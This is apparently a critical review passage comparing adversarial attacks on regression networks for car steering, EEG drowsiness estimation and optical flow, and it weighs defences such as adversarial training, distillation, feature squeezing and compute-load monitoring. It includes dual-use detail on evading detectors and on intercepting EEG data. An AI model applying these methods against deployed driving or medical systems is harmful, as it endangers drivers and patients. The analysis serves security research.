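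On the example image, the iterative attack shifted the output by 0.073. If the shift grows in proportion to the budget, the attack would need about 4.1 times its budget to reach 0.3, and AdvGAN had at least six times that budget. The difference in budget could plausibly explain the whole gap, although this is only one image and real networks are not linear over such distances.

The running times suggest that 0.01 was the limit on the total pixel change. On Epoch, five signed steps took 0.042 seconds, or about 0.0085 seconds each. At that speed, optimisation's 0.105 seconds would allow about 12 steps, enough to change a pixel by about 0.06. If the network is nearly linear, optimisation's shift of 0.309 on the example image would require a pixel change at least 4.2 times that of the iterative attack. With an iterative limit of 0.01, this is at least 0.04, which 12 steps could reach. With a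 limit of 0.05, it is at least 0.21, which would take more than 40 steps.

However, Deng and colleagues describe the iterative attack's perturbation on this image as a big distortion. They amplified it fivefold for display, but a change of 0.01 would still be faint. The evidence on the setting is therefore mixed.

Under either reading, all three steering networks are vulnerable, and the iterative attack gives the best evidence that small changes are enough, because it is the only one with a tight limit on pixel changes. It moved Epoch's output past the threshold on 59.2% of images while changing no pixel by more than 0.05. The differences between networks under this attack are also meaningful, since its settings were the same for all three. But the results don't show that AdvGAN or optimisation is a stronger method than signed steps, or that AdvGAN is stronger than optimisation.

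The same caution applies to the success of the universal attacks. Universal optimisation beat per-image optimisation on all three networks, but under the same limit on perturbation size, the best perturbation for each image is always at least as effective as a shared one. Deng and colleagues suggest that universal optimisation distorts images more than the other attacks.

Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Driving*, compared the two kinds of perturbation at equal strength. Averaged over 800 attacks, a perturbation made for each image shifted the steering output by 0.478, also on a scale from −1 to 1. A universal perturbation shifted it by 0.111, less than a quarter as much, and random noise by 0.002. The universal perturbation's average shift would fall well short of Deng and colleagues' threshold.

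### Later comparisons

The iterative attack did better in a more recent comparison. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. The attacks targeted the network that estimates the distance to the car ahead, and altered only the part of the image showing that car. The table gives the average error in metres at different distances.

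| Attack | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| One signed step | 18.34 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| Repeated signed steps (Auto-PGD) | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| Optimisation (CAP-Attack) | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |

Auto-PGD adapts its step size. CAP-Attack optimises a perturbation while the car is driving and carries it over from one frame to the next. Auto-PGD caused the larger error at every distance, the opposite of the order in Deng and colleagues' study. Like Deng and colleagues, Chen and colleagues state no common budget, so their table doesn't establish that signed steps are better, but it does weaken the argument that signed steps are weak because they are simple.

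Other studies have also given different gradient attacks the same budget. *AutoJoin* (2022) set the same maximum bounds for single-step and iterative attacks at each of five intensities. It tested them on the Nvidia steering network and the larger ResNet-50. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four pixel attacks on networks that plan a car's path, all with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Its iterative attacks took 20 steps of 2/255, though four would have been enough to reach the limit.

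No one appears to have published a rerun of all five steering attacks with a common budget, although the paper by Deng and colleagues has 147 citations in Scopus. They released their code, models and data, so a rerun should be feasible. It would be most informative at small budgets, because at 0.3 per pixel most of the attacks might succeed on nearly every image.

### Does AdvGAN learn to alter lanes?

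When Deng and colleagues amplified the perturbations on the example image, those from AdvGAN and its universal version looked like the yellow and white lane markings. The researchers concluded that the generators had learned that lanes matter for steering.

The pictures are weak evidence for this. If a steering network relies on lane markings, its gradient will tend to be largest there, and any attack that changes pixels in proportion to the gradient will produce a lane-like pattern. Signed steps use the same gradients but change almost every pixel by the same amount, which hides the pattern. The two pictures may therefore differ because the attacks' budgets limit pixel changes in different ways, rather than because of anything the generator learned.

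The universal version also adds the same pattern to every image, so the pattern can't depend on where the lanes are in each one. But because the camera is fixed to the car, lanes usually appear in similar places, and the attack could still work by adding faint marks there.

AdvGAN's perturbations succeeded on at most 2.5% of images when Deng and colleagues tried them on another network, which is further evidence against the explanation. All three networks need information about the road's direction, so a perturbation that convincingly moved a lane should affect all of them. A better test would be to stop the generator from changing pixels near the lanes and measure how much of the deviation remains.

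### Do more complex networks resist better?

Deng and colleagues recommend complex networks for cars with enough computing power, because VGG16 was the hardest to attack with signed steps. But the number of parameters doesn't explain the results. Epoch has more than five times as many parameters as the Nvidia network, but the iterative attack succeeded on Epoch almost twice as often.

Chernikova and colleagues also found the Nvidia design harder to attack than Epoch, and they too suggested complexity as the reason. But their Nvidia network was larger than their Epoch network, with 467 million parameters against 25 million, whereas in the other study it was smaller. The Nvidia design's advantage therefore probably comes from something other than size.

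Depth fits the results better. Epoch has three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, while the Nvidia design has five and VGG16 has many more. But three networks are too few to separate the effect of depth from other differences, such as layer type and training. The ranking also depends on the attack. Under the optimisation attack, Epoch was the most resistant, at 91.2%, and the Nvidia network was the least, at 99.3%.

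Changing one part of a network at a time gives clearer evidence. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022) compared steering networks with and without attention modules, which let a network give more weight to some parts of an image. The modules improved robustness, measured by squared error under attack, by up to 54% on one network and 56% on another. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), path-predicting networks with attention did only modestly better than simpler ones, and only in some configurations. An iterative attack often moved the end of the predicted path more than 5 metres further from the path an expert driver took. A more complex design may therefore help somewhat, but it does not remove the need for a defence.

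### Transfer between the networks

Deng and colleagues also made perturbations for one network and tried them on the other two. The table shows the success rates.

| Made for → tried on | Universal optimisation | AdvGAN | Universal AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch → Nvidia | 5.4% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| Epoch → VGG16 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Nvidia → Epoch | 9.8% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| Nvidia → VGG16 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
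| VGG16 → Epoch | 3.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| VGG16 → Nvidia | 30.0% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Average | 8.7% | 0.7% | 3.7% |

The average over all 18 tests is about 4%. Deng and colleagues suggest that perturbations made for VGG16 transfer best, but this depends entirely on the 30.0% result. Without it, the average for VGG16 perturbations is 1.5%, compared with 5.0% for those made for the Nvidia network.

Deng and colleagues point out that attacks usually transfer much better between classifiers. A common explanation is that classifiers trained on the same task learn similar functions and decision boundaries. Deng's team suggests that regression networks may instead fit different hyperplanes, so the direction that moves one network's output has little effect on another's. They present this as a hypothesis and didn't test it directly by comparing the networks' gradients.

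The success threshold offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Suppose a perturbation has half as much effect on a second network as on the one it was made for. If the deviations on the example image were typical, universal optimisation would shift the second network's prediction by 0.36 and succeed. Universal AdvGAN would shift it by 0.25 and AdvGAN by 0.20, so both would fail, although 0.20 is still about twice the networks' usual error. The three attacks' average transfer rates follow the same order as their deviations on that image. Perturbations could therefore transfer fairly well and still have low success rates, because their effect on the original network wasn't far enough above the threshold. Reporting the average deviation on the second network would show whether this happened.

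Deng and colleagues also did not test transfer for the iterative and optimisation attacks, because these need the model's gradients while the car is driving. But an attacker could get gradients from a substitute network run alongside the real one. Meng and colleagues report that both kinds of attack transfer between models that interpret EEG recordings.

Attacks can also transfer well between driving networks that share components. *Beyond Crash* (2026) made adversarial patches (perturbations confined to one area of the scene) for one driving network and tested them on two versions of another. The networks differed in their later layers but used the same type of network to process images. The patches reached 100% on one of the study's two success measures, and on the other they roughly matched an attacker with full access.

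Deng and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should keep their networks secret. That would probably help, but 4% is not a reliable estimate of the remaining risk, because their attackers trained a substitute separately and never queried the target. An attacker who can query the target can keep retraining the substitute on the target's outputs, as Xiao and colleagues did with AdvGAN.

### Running time and detection by monitoring

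Only the two attacks that search separately for each image noticeably slowed the networks down. The table shows the extra load each attack placed on the computer, with memory and processor use given as ranges across the three networks.

| Attack | Added seconds per image: Epoch, Nvidia, VGG16 | Extra GPU memory | Extra GPU use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 0.042, 0.062, 0.062 | 10–51% | 17–36% |
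| Optimisation | 0.105, 0.105, 0.244 | 10–51% | 19–35% |
| Universal optimisation | about 0 | 0.3–1.7% | 1% |
| AdvGAN | 0.005, 0.006, 0.006 | 0.8–4.0% | 1% |
| Universal AdvGAN | about 0 | 0.2–2.1% | 1% |

If a camera delivers 20 images a second, an attack has 0.05 seconds for each. The iterative attack could just keep up on Epoch, while optimisation would take twice the available time. These figures exclude the time spent training the generators and preparing the universal perturbations.

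Some timings look unreliable. For four of the five attacks, the Nvidia and VGG16 times are identical to five decimal places. This is plausible for AdvGAN, whose generator runs independently of the steering network, but not for the iterative attack, which has to backpropagate through networks of very different sizes. One of the two sets was probably copied by mistake.

The time an optimisation attack takes also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Chernikova and colleagues searched over nine values of the weight that balances perturbation size against success, which took about 5 seconds per image on their Epoch classifier and 25 on the Nvidia one. Wu and colleagues report that both of their attacks run in real time on a CPU alone.

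Deng and colleagues propose detecting attacks by the extra computing load they create. Cars often have systems that monitor their own computers, and a sudden rise in memory or processor use could reveal the iterative and optimisation attacks. The universal attacks would be almost impossible to detect this way, and AdvGAN would be hard to detect on the larger networks. The method also works only if the attacker's software runs on the same computer as the steering network, since computing perturbations on separate hardware would not add to that computer's load. Deng and colleagues measured the extra load but not how often a monitoring system would catch an attack or raise a false alarm.

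### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked inputs. For each of three networks, Deng and colleagues used each of five attacks to make a set of adversarial images, added the set to the training data, and retrained the network. They then ran every attack on each of the 15 retrained networks. The table shows the success rates before retraining and their range over the five retrained versions of each network.

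| Attack | Epoch | Nvidia | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 59.2% → 39.3–53.2% | 31.8% → 11.2–16.0% | 16.2% → 3.1–7.3% |
| Optimisation | 91.2% → 90.3–96.8% | 99.3% → 90.3–99.6% | 95.8% → 96.8–100% |
| Universal optimisation | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% | 99.9% → 99.9–100% |
| AdvGAN | 99.5% → 99.8–100% | 99.5% → 99.7–99.8% | 98.0% → 98.3–99.8% |
| Universal AdvGAN | 99.8% → 99.1–99.6% | 96.4% → 89.5–96.3% | 96.3% → 91.8–99.2% |

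Epoch's starting rates for universal optimisation and AdvGAN are slightly lower here than the 100% reported earlier in the same paper, but the differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

Retraining clearly helped only against the iterative attack, which also had the tightest known limit on its perturbations. If retraining makes a network half as sensitive, an attack that could barely reach the threshold will fail, but one with several times the budget it needs will still succeed. The defence results therefore don't show that signed steps are easier to defend against than AdvGAN.

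Which attack supplied the training images also made surprisingly little difference. AdvGAN images protected VGG16 best against the iterative attack, cutting the attack's success rate to 3.1%, compared with 5.8% for images from the iterative attack itself. Part of the benefit may have come simply from training again on more images. Retraining on ordinary images, or on images with random noise, would have tested this.

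The effect on ordinary accuracy was mixed. The Nvidia network's RMSE rose in all five versions, from 0.1055 to as much as 0.1162, but VGG16's fell to 0.0788 in its best version.

Adversarial training usually works differently. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the goal is to choose the network's parameters θ to minimise the average worst-case loss:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + r), y) ].

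The worst perturbation r depends on the current parameters, so it changes as the network learns. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes even the early single-step version of adversarial training as adding new adversarial examples in each training iteration. Deng and colleagues made their examples only once, using the original network. The retrained network learned to handle those images, but an attacker could use its new gradients to search for others. Their results show that adding stored examples defends poorly against attacks with large budgets, but are only weak evidence about standard adversarial training.

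Chen and colleagues also retrained on stored examples and report much better results. After they trained the distance network on a mixture of attacks, its average error under Auto-PGD at distances below 20 metres fell from 34.45 to 5.84 metres. But they tested it on stored images from the same four attacks, apparently without attacking the retrained network afresh. The old perturbations may no longer fit the new parameters, so the result probably overstates the protection. Retraining also made the network more vulnerable to random noise at longer range. Between 60 and 80 metres, noise had barely affected the original network but produced an average error of −43.04 metres in the retrained one.

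### Distillation and feature squeezing

Defensive distillation was originally a method for classifiers, in which a new network learns from the class probabilities of an old one. A steering network doesn't output class probabilities, so Deng and colleagues trained the new network to match both the old network's steering output and the values in its last hidden layers. They tried seven weights for the hidden-layer part. With a weight of 0.1, the iterative attack's success rate on Epoch fell from about 60% to about 10%, a larger drop than they achieved on that network with adversarial training. Distillation also gave some protection against the optimisation attack but did not stop the others.

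The paper attributes the difference to distillation smoothing the network's gradients, whereas AdvGAN learns important features. But AdvGAN's generator also learns from gradients passed back through the attacked network, so its success suggests that distillation left those gradients usable. AdvGAN's larger budget again seems the simpler explanation.

Feature squeezing tries to detect attacks instead of preventing them. The steering network processes each image twice, once as it is and once after a simple filter that should remove small perturbations. If the two outputs differ by more than a chosen amount, the system flags the image. Deng and colleagues used one filter that reduces brightness to 16 levels and another that replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 by 2 block.

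With a detection threshold of 0.01, the method caught almost all attacks but also flagged up to 40% of ordinary images. At 0.05 it caught about 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of ordinary images, and at higher thresholds it caught far fewer attacks. Even a 5% false alarm rate would mean about one false alarm a second for a camera taking 20 images a second. A practical system would probably have to wait for several flagged images in a row. Deng and colleagues did not test this or any combination of defences, although they recommend using several together because no single defence stopped all five attacks.

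Chen and colleagues used similar filters to repair images instead of flagging them. At distances below 20 metres, reducing the number of brightness levels lowered the average error under Auto-PGD only from 34.45 to 28.87 metres, and median filtering lowered it to 25.57. A diffusion model, which reconstructs a clean image from a damaged one, lowered it to 4.98 metres but took 1 to 2 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car.

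The attacks Deng and colleagues tested were also not designed to evade feature squeezing. The researchers mention an existing optimisation attack that can evade it, but they left it out because it takes 20 to 30 seconds for a single small image of a handwritten digit. That is too slow for an attacker who needs a new perturbation for every frame. An attacker who prepares a universal perturbation before the car is on the road has no such time limit, and could include the feature-squeezing filters in the optimisation.

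## Two attacks on drowsiness and reaction-time estimates from EEG

Meng and colleagues gave their optimisation attack, CW-R, and their iterative attack, IFGSM-R, the same goal of raising a model's output by at least 0.2, and measured how large a perturbation each needed. This makes their comparison easier to interpret than that of Deng and colleagues, who compared success rates for attacks with unequal budgets. However, the L2 measure that Meng and colleagues used favours CW-R.

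### Data and models

The driving data comes from a sustained-attention task. *Fatigue Detection with Spatial-Temporal Fusion Method on Covariance Manifolds of Electroencephalography* describes a version in which people drive through a virtual night scene at 100 km/h while the car drifts out of its lane at random moments. They steer back as quickly as they can, and a slower reaction indicates more drowsiness. The other dataset comes from the psychomotor vigilance task, which measures how quickly people respond to a visual signal.

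Meng and colleagues attacked ridge regression models, which are linear models with a penalty on large weights, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks. In the within-subject setting, a model is trained and tested on recordings from the same person, while in the cross-subject setting it makes predictions for someone new.

The models' RMSE was 0.13 to 0.18 within subjects and 0.21 to 0.24 across subjects. The required shift of 0.2 is therefore 0.8 to 1.5 times the RMSE, compared with about three times for the steering networks. Cross-subject estimation is generally difficult. When *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) tested pre-trained EEG models on estimating the alertness of 21 people, most did about as badly as always predicting the average, or worse.

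Both attacks only raised the output. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in physiological computing* that an attack could make a drowsy driver look alert, but that would require lowering the output. If the models are nearly linear, lowering the output should take a perturbation of about the same size as raising it, but Meng and colleagues did not report testing this.

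### Success rates and distortion

The table gives results for six of the eight combinations of data, model and setting. Distortion is the average L2 norm of the perturbation. CW-R's mean shift was 0.200 in all six cases.

| Data, model and setting | CW-R success | IFGSM-R success | CW-R distortion | IFGSM-R distortion | IFGSM-R mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, MLP, within-subject | 99.94% | 99.54% | 0.59 | 1.73 | 0.245 |
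| Driving, ridge, cross-subject | 99.97% | 98.97% | 0.87 | 2.69 | 0.229 |
| Driving, MLP, cross-subject | 100% | 99.97% | 0.40 | 1.34 | 0.260 |
| Reaction time, MLP, within-subject | 100% | 99.19% | 3.70 | 7.84 | 0.220 |
| Reaction time, ridge, cross-subject | 99.81% | 99.94% | 0.47 | 1.53 | 0.227 |
| Reaction time, MLP, cross-subject | 99.91% | 99.56% | 0.53 | 2.31 | 0.255 |

For the cross-subject ridge model on the reaction-time data, Meng and colleagues report that IFGSM-R succeeded on 99.94% of recordings and CW-R on 99.81%. This contradicts their statement that CW-R always had the slightly higher success rate, but the error hardly matters because both methods succeeded almost every time.

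The distortion figures separate the methods much more clearly. IFGSM-R's perturbations were between 2.1 and 4.3 times as long as CW-R's.

The distortion needed could depend even more on whether the model was within-subject or cross-subject than on the attack. On the reaction-time data, CW-R needed a distortion of 3.70 to move the within-subject MLP but only 0.53 for the cross-subject one. For ridge regression, the figures were 6.75 and 0.47, a factor of 14. This may be because the cross-subject models had weaker penalties on their weights, or because the recordings had a different scale.

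Meng and colleagues also report that the attacks greatly increased the RMSE, but this adds little information. For the within-subject driving MLP, CW-R raised the RMSE from 0.136 to 0.237, which is close to the 0.242 that would result from adding 0.2 to every output of an unbiased model with the same original error.

### Why signed steps gave longer perturbations

Overshooting the target explains only a small part of IFGSM-R's extra distortion. Against the within-subject driving MLP, IFGSM-R shifted the output by 0.245 on average, about 23% more than CW-R did. If the model is nearly linear, scaling the perturbations back to a shift of 0.200 would reduce their distortion from 1.73 to about 1.41, still 2.4 times CW-R's 0.59. With the same correction, IFGSM-R's distortion in the other five cases is still between 1.9 and 3.4 times CW-R's.

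The overshoot probably comes from the step size. IFGSM-R stops only after a full step takes the output past the target, so on average it should overshoot by roughly half a step's change in output. An overshoot of 0.045 would then mean that each step shifted the output by about 0.09, so about three steps were enough. An attacker could remove most of the overshoot by shrinking the final perturbation until the output just reaches the target, which requires extra predictions but no extra gradients.

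Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the signed steps, which waste L2 distortion on inputs that matter little. In a linear model where about a sixth of the inputs had equal weights and the rest had weights close to zero, a signed perturbation would be 2.4 times as long as the shortest one with the same effect on the output. EEG models could plausibly have such uneven weights, since some electrodes may be much more informative than others.

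A similar pattern appears in attacks on EEG classifiers. In *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), repeated signed steps gave only slightly smaller L2 norms than a single signed step, while the Carlini–Wagner attack gave much smaller ones. The paper attributes this to the Carlini–Wagner attack's repeated optimisation. But the attack also minimises the L2 norm directly, so the comparison doesn't show how much the longer search contributed. Repeated steps proportional to the gradient would be a useful third method, because they suit the L2 norm without CW-R's long search.

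#### Choosing the budget from a grid

On a linear model, IFGSM-R returns the same perturbation for all of the 30 budgets that are large enough to reach the target. If five steps of 0.001 reach it, the attack stops there, whether the budget is 0.005 or 0.03.

On a curved model, the budget can change the result. Inputs that reach the limit stop moving outward, but later steps can still reverse inputs whose gradients have changed sign. Choosing the smallest budget that works limits the largest change to any single input, but it doesn't minimise the L2 norm. The attacker can choose a budget for each recording or one for the whole dataset, but a shared budget has to be large enough for the most difficult recordings.

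### Random noise

Meng and colleagues also added Gaussian noise with a slightly larger L2 norm than IFGSM-R's perturbations. The noise never raised an output by 0.2, and the mean output and RMSE stayed the same to four decimal places.

This is unsurprising because the inputs were so large. IFGSM-R could change each value by at most 0.025, yet its average distortion on the within-subject reaction-time MLP was 7.84, which requires at least 98,000 values. The noise would typically shift the output of a nearly linear model with that many inputs by only about 0.001.

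The noise also spread its energy across all frequencies. The perturbations that CW-R and IFGSM-R made for this network were concentrated between 3 and 10 Hz, which suggests that the network relied on slow brain waves. Random noise limited to those frequencies would have been a stronger baseline.

### Transfer between ridge regression and the MLP

In the within-subject models for reaction time, perturbations made for the MLP also raised the output of ridge regression considerably, though they had less effect on it than on the MLP. The results in the other direction were similar. Meng and colleagues plotted these outputs but did not give success rates.

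The distortion figures give a rough idea of how much transfer was possible. To raise the output by 0.2, CW-R needed an average L2 norm of 3.70 for the MLP and 6.75 for ridge regression. If both models are nearly linear and CW-R found almost the shortest perturbations, these limits follow:

| Perturbation | Average L2 norm | Tried on | Largest expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-R, made for the MLP | 3.70 | Ridge regression | 0.11 |
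| IFGSM-R, made for the MLP | 7.84 | Ridge regression | 0.23 |
| CW-R, made for ridge regression | 6.75 | MLP | 0.36 |

A typical CW-R perturbation made for the MLP would therefore miss the 0.2 target on ridge regression, even if both models responded to the same pattern. IFGSM-R's larger perturbations might reach it. Extra distortion is a disadvantage when the attacker knows the model, but it can help a perturbation transfer to another model.

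These limits also affect the comparison with the steering networks, where transfer was poor. Deng and colleagues counted only deviations above 0.3. Meng and colleagues looked at outputs, so an average rise of 0.1 would look like good transfer in their study even if no recording reached the 0.2 target. The two studies' results may therefore differ partly because they measured success differently.

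Attacks may also transfer better between the EEG models. Both were simple and were trained on the same person's recordings, so they may have learned similar functions. They may also have relied on the same slow brain waves. A perturbation that strengthens those waves would then affect both models, even if they weighted the waves differently.

More recent work supports the idea that shared features help attacks transfer between models. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, studied private EEG classifiers built on publicly released encoders, networks that turn recordings into general-purpose features. An attacker with the encoder and a small set of labelled recordings could make perturbations that worked on the private classifiers without querying them. Cong and colleagues argue that the private models keep part of the encoder's gradient structure, but they did not test regression models.

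Meng and colleagues tested transfer using a substitute model trained on the victim's own recordings. An attacker would more often have only other people's recordings, and the attack might then transfer less well.

### Altering features or recordings

Many EEG models work from computed features, such as brain-wave power in a frequency band. An attack on the features alone could produce a set of values that no real recording has. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) uses the term "inverse feature-mapping problem" for the task of getting from altered features back to a real input. The problem arose in *Perturbing BEAMs*, an attack on epilepsy models that use maps of brain activity. The conversion from EEG to maps is not differentiable, so the attack needed an additional method to carry the perturbations back to the recordings.

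Meng and colleagues seem to have avoided this problem. Their inputs had at least 98,000 values, so they must have been recordings and not short lists of features. Their plots also show the original and attacked EEG signals almost completely overlapping.

An attack on features would also hide the importance of timing. Suppose a model uses the power of a brain wave, which is proportional to the square of its amplitude. Adding a wave of the same frequency and a tenth of the amplitude raises the power by 21% if the two waves are in step, but lowers it by 19% if they are exactly out of step. If the timing is random, the average increase is only 1%. An attacker who alters the recording therefore needs to know the timing, unlike one who can change the power value directly.

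Altering a recording on a computer is still easier than altering one while a device is in use. Wu and colleagues list four practical limits of the attacks by Meng and colleagues:

- Each recording needs its own perturbation.
- Each electrode's signal needs its own perturbation.
- The attacker must have the complete recording before computing the perturbation.
- The attacker must know exactly when the recording starts.

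The attacker needs the complete recording to compute the perturbation, and by then it is too late to alter the beginning. This is a serious obstacle because the perturbations were spread almost evenly over time. An attacker who intercepts the data could hold it back until the recording is complete, although a long delay might be noticeable. Wu and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a Bluetooth attack tool intercepted and changed data from a consumer EEG headset.

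### Later work

EEG attacks have since become more practical, but mainly against classifiers. *Tiny noise, big mistakes* describes an attack on systems that let people spell words using brain signals. The attack uses a fixed perturbation prepared in advance, so the attacker doesn't need to see the whole recording, but still needs exact timing for the best results. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) calls the earlier attacks, including the one on regression, "mostly theoretical". Its own attack inserts simple pulses into the training data so that the same pulses can later trigger a chosen output.

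There seems to be no published follow-up that attacks EEG regression models. Of the seven attacks on brain–computer interfaces in Wu and colleagues' review, only the one by Meng and colleagues targets regression. Cong and colleagues (2026) and *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) cite the same work for regression. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between CW-R and IFGSM-R with a norm that suits both methods or with equal computing time.

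Outside EEG, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) describes an attack on a model that predicts blood glucose, using data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The attack keeps the altered inputs within the patients' physiological limits. It aims to push normal or low predictions above 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or 180 mg/dL after a meal, so that the patient appears to have high blood sugar. These cutoffs have a medical meaning, whereas Meng and colleagues did not tie their shift of 0.2 to the point at which a driver becomes unsafe.

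## Optical flow: two attacks compared at equal perturbation size

Optical flow is the apparent motion between two successive video frames. A flow network is a regression model that takes both frames and outputs a two-dimensional vector for each pixel, estimating how far the pixel moved horizontally and vertically. For a pair of 1,242 by 375 pixel frames from KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, the network takes in about 2.8 million colour values and outputs 931,500 numbers.

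The usual measure of distance between two flow fields is the average endpoint error (AEE), which is the length of the difference between their vectors at each pixel, averaged over the image. If the two vectors at a pixel are (3, 4) and (0, 0), the error at that pixel is 5 pixels.

In *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) compared their own optimisation attack, PCFA, with I-FGSM. Unlike the steering study, theirs measured the size of both attacks' perturbations and compared the results at equal size.

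### Attack strength and robustness

Schmalfuss and colleagues fix the perturbation budget and measure two things:

- **Attack strength** is the AEE between the attacked flow and the attacker's target. A smaller value means a stronger attack.
- **Adversarial robustness** is the AEE between the attacked flow and the network's original flow. A larger value, confusingly, means a less robust network.

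The comparison fixes the perturbation size rather than the deviation because a small perturbation may not be able to produce a given flow field, and because it is unclear whether a network can output every possible target.

The two quantities can disagree. Suppose the original flow at a pixel is (10, 0) and the attacker wants zero flow.

| Attacked flow | Distance to target | Distance to original flow |
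|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 8 |
| (10, 9) | 13.5 | 9 |

The second attack disturbs the output more but has moved it away from the target. A single measure of deviation would rank it first.

Neither quantity uses the true flow, for two reasons. Comparing the output with the true flow measures accuracy, which Schmalfuss and colleagues want to keep separate from robustness because improving one may harm the other. The altered frames may also have a different true flow, which nobody knows. This second reason is weak for a faint perturbation that leaves the scene unchanged. It is stronger when the attacker adds the same pattern to both frames, because that pattern does not move between them.

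### How PCFA works

PCFA looks for the perturbation r, covering both frames, that brings the flow closest to the target while

‖r‖₂ ≤ ε√(2IC).

Here I is the number of pixels per frame and C the number of colour channels. The square root makes the budget independent of image size, so an ε of 0.005 means a typical (root mean square) change of 0.5% of the colour range. For a pair of KITTI frames, that is an L2 norm of about 8.4. The budget does not limit the change to any single value, so an attacker could use all of it to change 69 colour values from 0 to 1.

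Writing B for this limit, the attack minimises

loss(attacked flow, target) + μ·max(0, ‖r‖₂² − B²).

The second term is an exact penalty. It is zero within the budget, and just outside the budget the penalty rises by 2μB for each unit of extra length. As with the hinge loss in CW-R, a large but finite weight is enough to keep the best solution within the budget, but PCFA applies the hinge to the size of the perturbation rather than to the output. Most of the experiments used a μ of 500,000.

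The attack on one pair of frames then runs as follows:

1. Write each altered frame as ½(tanh(w) + 1), as in CW-R.
2. Run the network on the altered frames and compute the loss and the penalty.
3. Update w with L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves.
4. Repeat for 20 L-BFGS steps.

L-BFGS is designed for smooth functions, but this objective has a kink at the edge of the budget, where the best perturbation usually lies. Schmalfuss and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that the optimiser worked well in practice.

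### Choosing the loss and the target

The choice of loss hardly affects signed steps when a model has one output, but it matters a great deal with 931,500 outputs because the loss determines how much weight each pixel gets. Schmalfuss and colleagues tested three losses on RAFT, one of the most accurate flow networks at the time, with zero flow as the target and an ε of 0.005. The table gives the remaining distance to the target in pixels.

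| Loss | Clipping to the valid range | tanh substitution |
|---|---|---|
| AEE | 3.76 | 3.54 |
| Mean squared error | 10.51 | 7.46 |
| Cosine similarity | 32.37 | 32.37 |

AEE was the best loss, but it had an advantage because it was also used to measure success. Squared error gives the most weight to pixels whose flow is furthest from the target, while AEE gives every pixel equal weight in the gradient until its flow reaches the target.

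Cosine similarity, which both earlier attacks on optical flow had used, measures only the angle between two vectors. A zero vector has no direction, so this loss gave the attack no usable gradient and the flow never changed. The 32.37 is therefore also the average length of RAFT's original flow vectors.

The other target was the original flow reversed. RAFT's initial flow is about 65 pixels from this target, twice its average flow length. The AEE loss with the tanh substitution reduced the distance to 18.84 pixels. With cosine similarity, the attack ended further from the target than it began, at 86 pixels with the substitution and 129 with clipping. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a vector can point in the right direction and still be far too long. The clipped version also moved the flow 81 pixels from the original, so it would look very strong if judged by robustness alone, even though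 it failed to approach the target.

### The case against I-FGSM

Schrodi, Saikia and Brox had already attacked flow networks with I-FGSM in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2022) and found that they could bias the output towards any target. In the version Schmalfuss and colleagues describe, I-FGSM takes N signed steps of size ε/N. The steps add up to ε, so the perturbation cannot exceed its L-infinity limit, but the attack has to stop as soon as the first inputs reach that limit.

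With ten steps, one step in the wrong direction leaves an input at 80% of the budget with no steps left to correct it, as in the curved two-input model earlier.

The attack computes a new gradient at every step, so Schmalfuss and colleagues go too far when they say that fixing the number of steps in this way "comes down to a one-shot optimization". They are right that the attack can't keep searching near the edge of the budget, but that is a limit of this stopping rule, not of signed steps in general. Kurakin and colleagues allowed some extra steps in their original version, and projected gradient descent (PGD) can take as many as the attacker likes.

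### PCFA against I-FGSM

The comparison covered five networks and five values of ε from 0.0005 to 0.05. Both attacks used zero flow as the target and AEE as the loss. I-FGSM took ten steps. Because I-FGSM cannot take an L2 budget, Schmalfuss and colleagues gave it an L-infinity budget of the same ε, measured the L2 norm of the resulting perturbation, and plotted attack strength against that norm.

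PCFA came closer to the target than I-FGSM on every network and at every perturbation size. At an ε of about 0.01 and above, I-FGSM moved the flow about as far from the original as PCFA did, but not as close to zero. At those sizes, an attacker who only wants the flow to be wrong would lose little by using I-FGSM.

Plotting the results against the L2 norm favours PCFA, because PCFA is designed for that norm and I-FGSM's signed steps are not. The EEG comparison has the same bias. The measurements are still fair, since an L-infinity limit of ε also keeps the typical change at or below ε, so I-FGSM didn't get a larger L2 budget. The order could easily be reversed if the results were plotted against the largest change to any single value, because PCFA doesn't limit that change.

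They consider two attacks fully comparable if they have the same target, norm and budget. This comparison uses the same target but different norms. I-FGSM also computes ten gradients per pair of frames, while PCFA takes 20 L-BFGS steps, each of which may need more than one gradient. The experiment therefore can't show whether PCFA's lead comes from the norm, the stopping rule, the extra computation or the better optimiser.

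### Would more signed steps close the gap?

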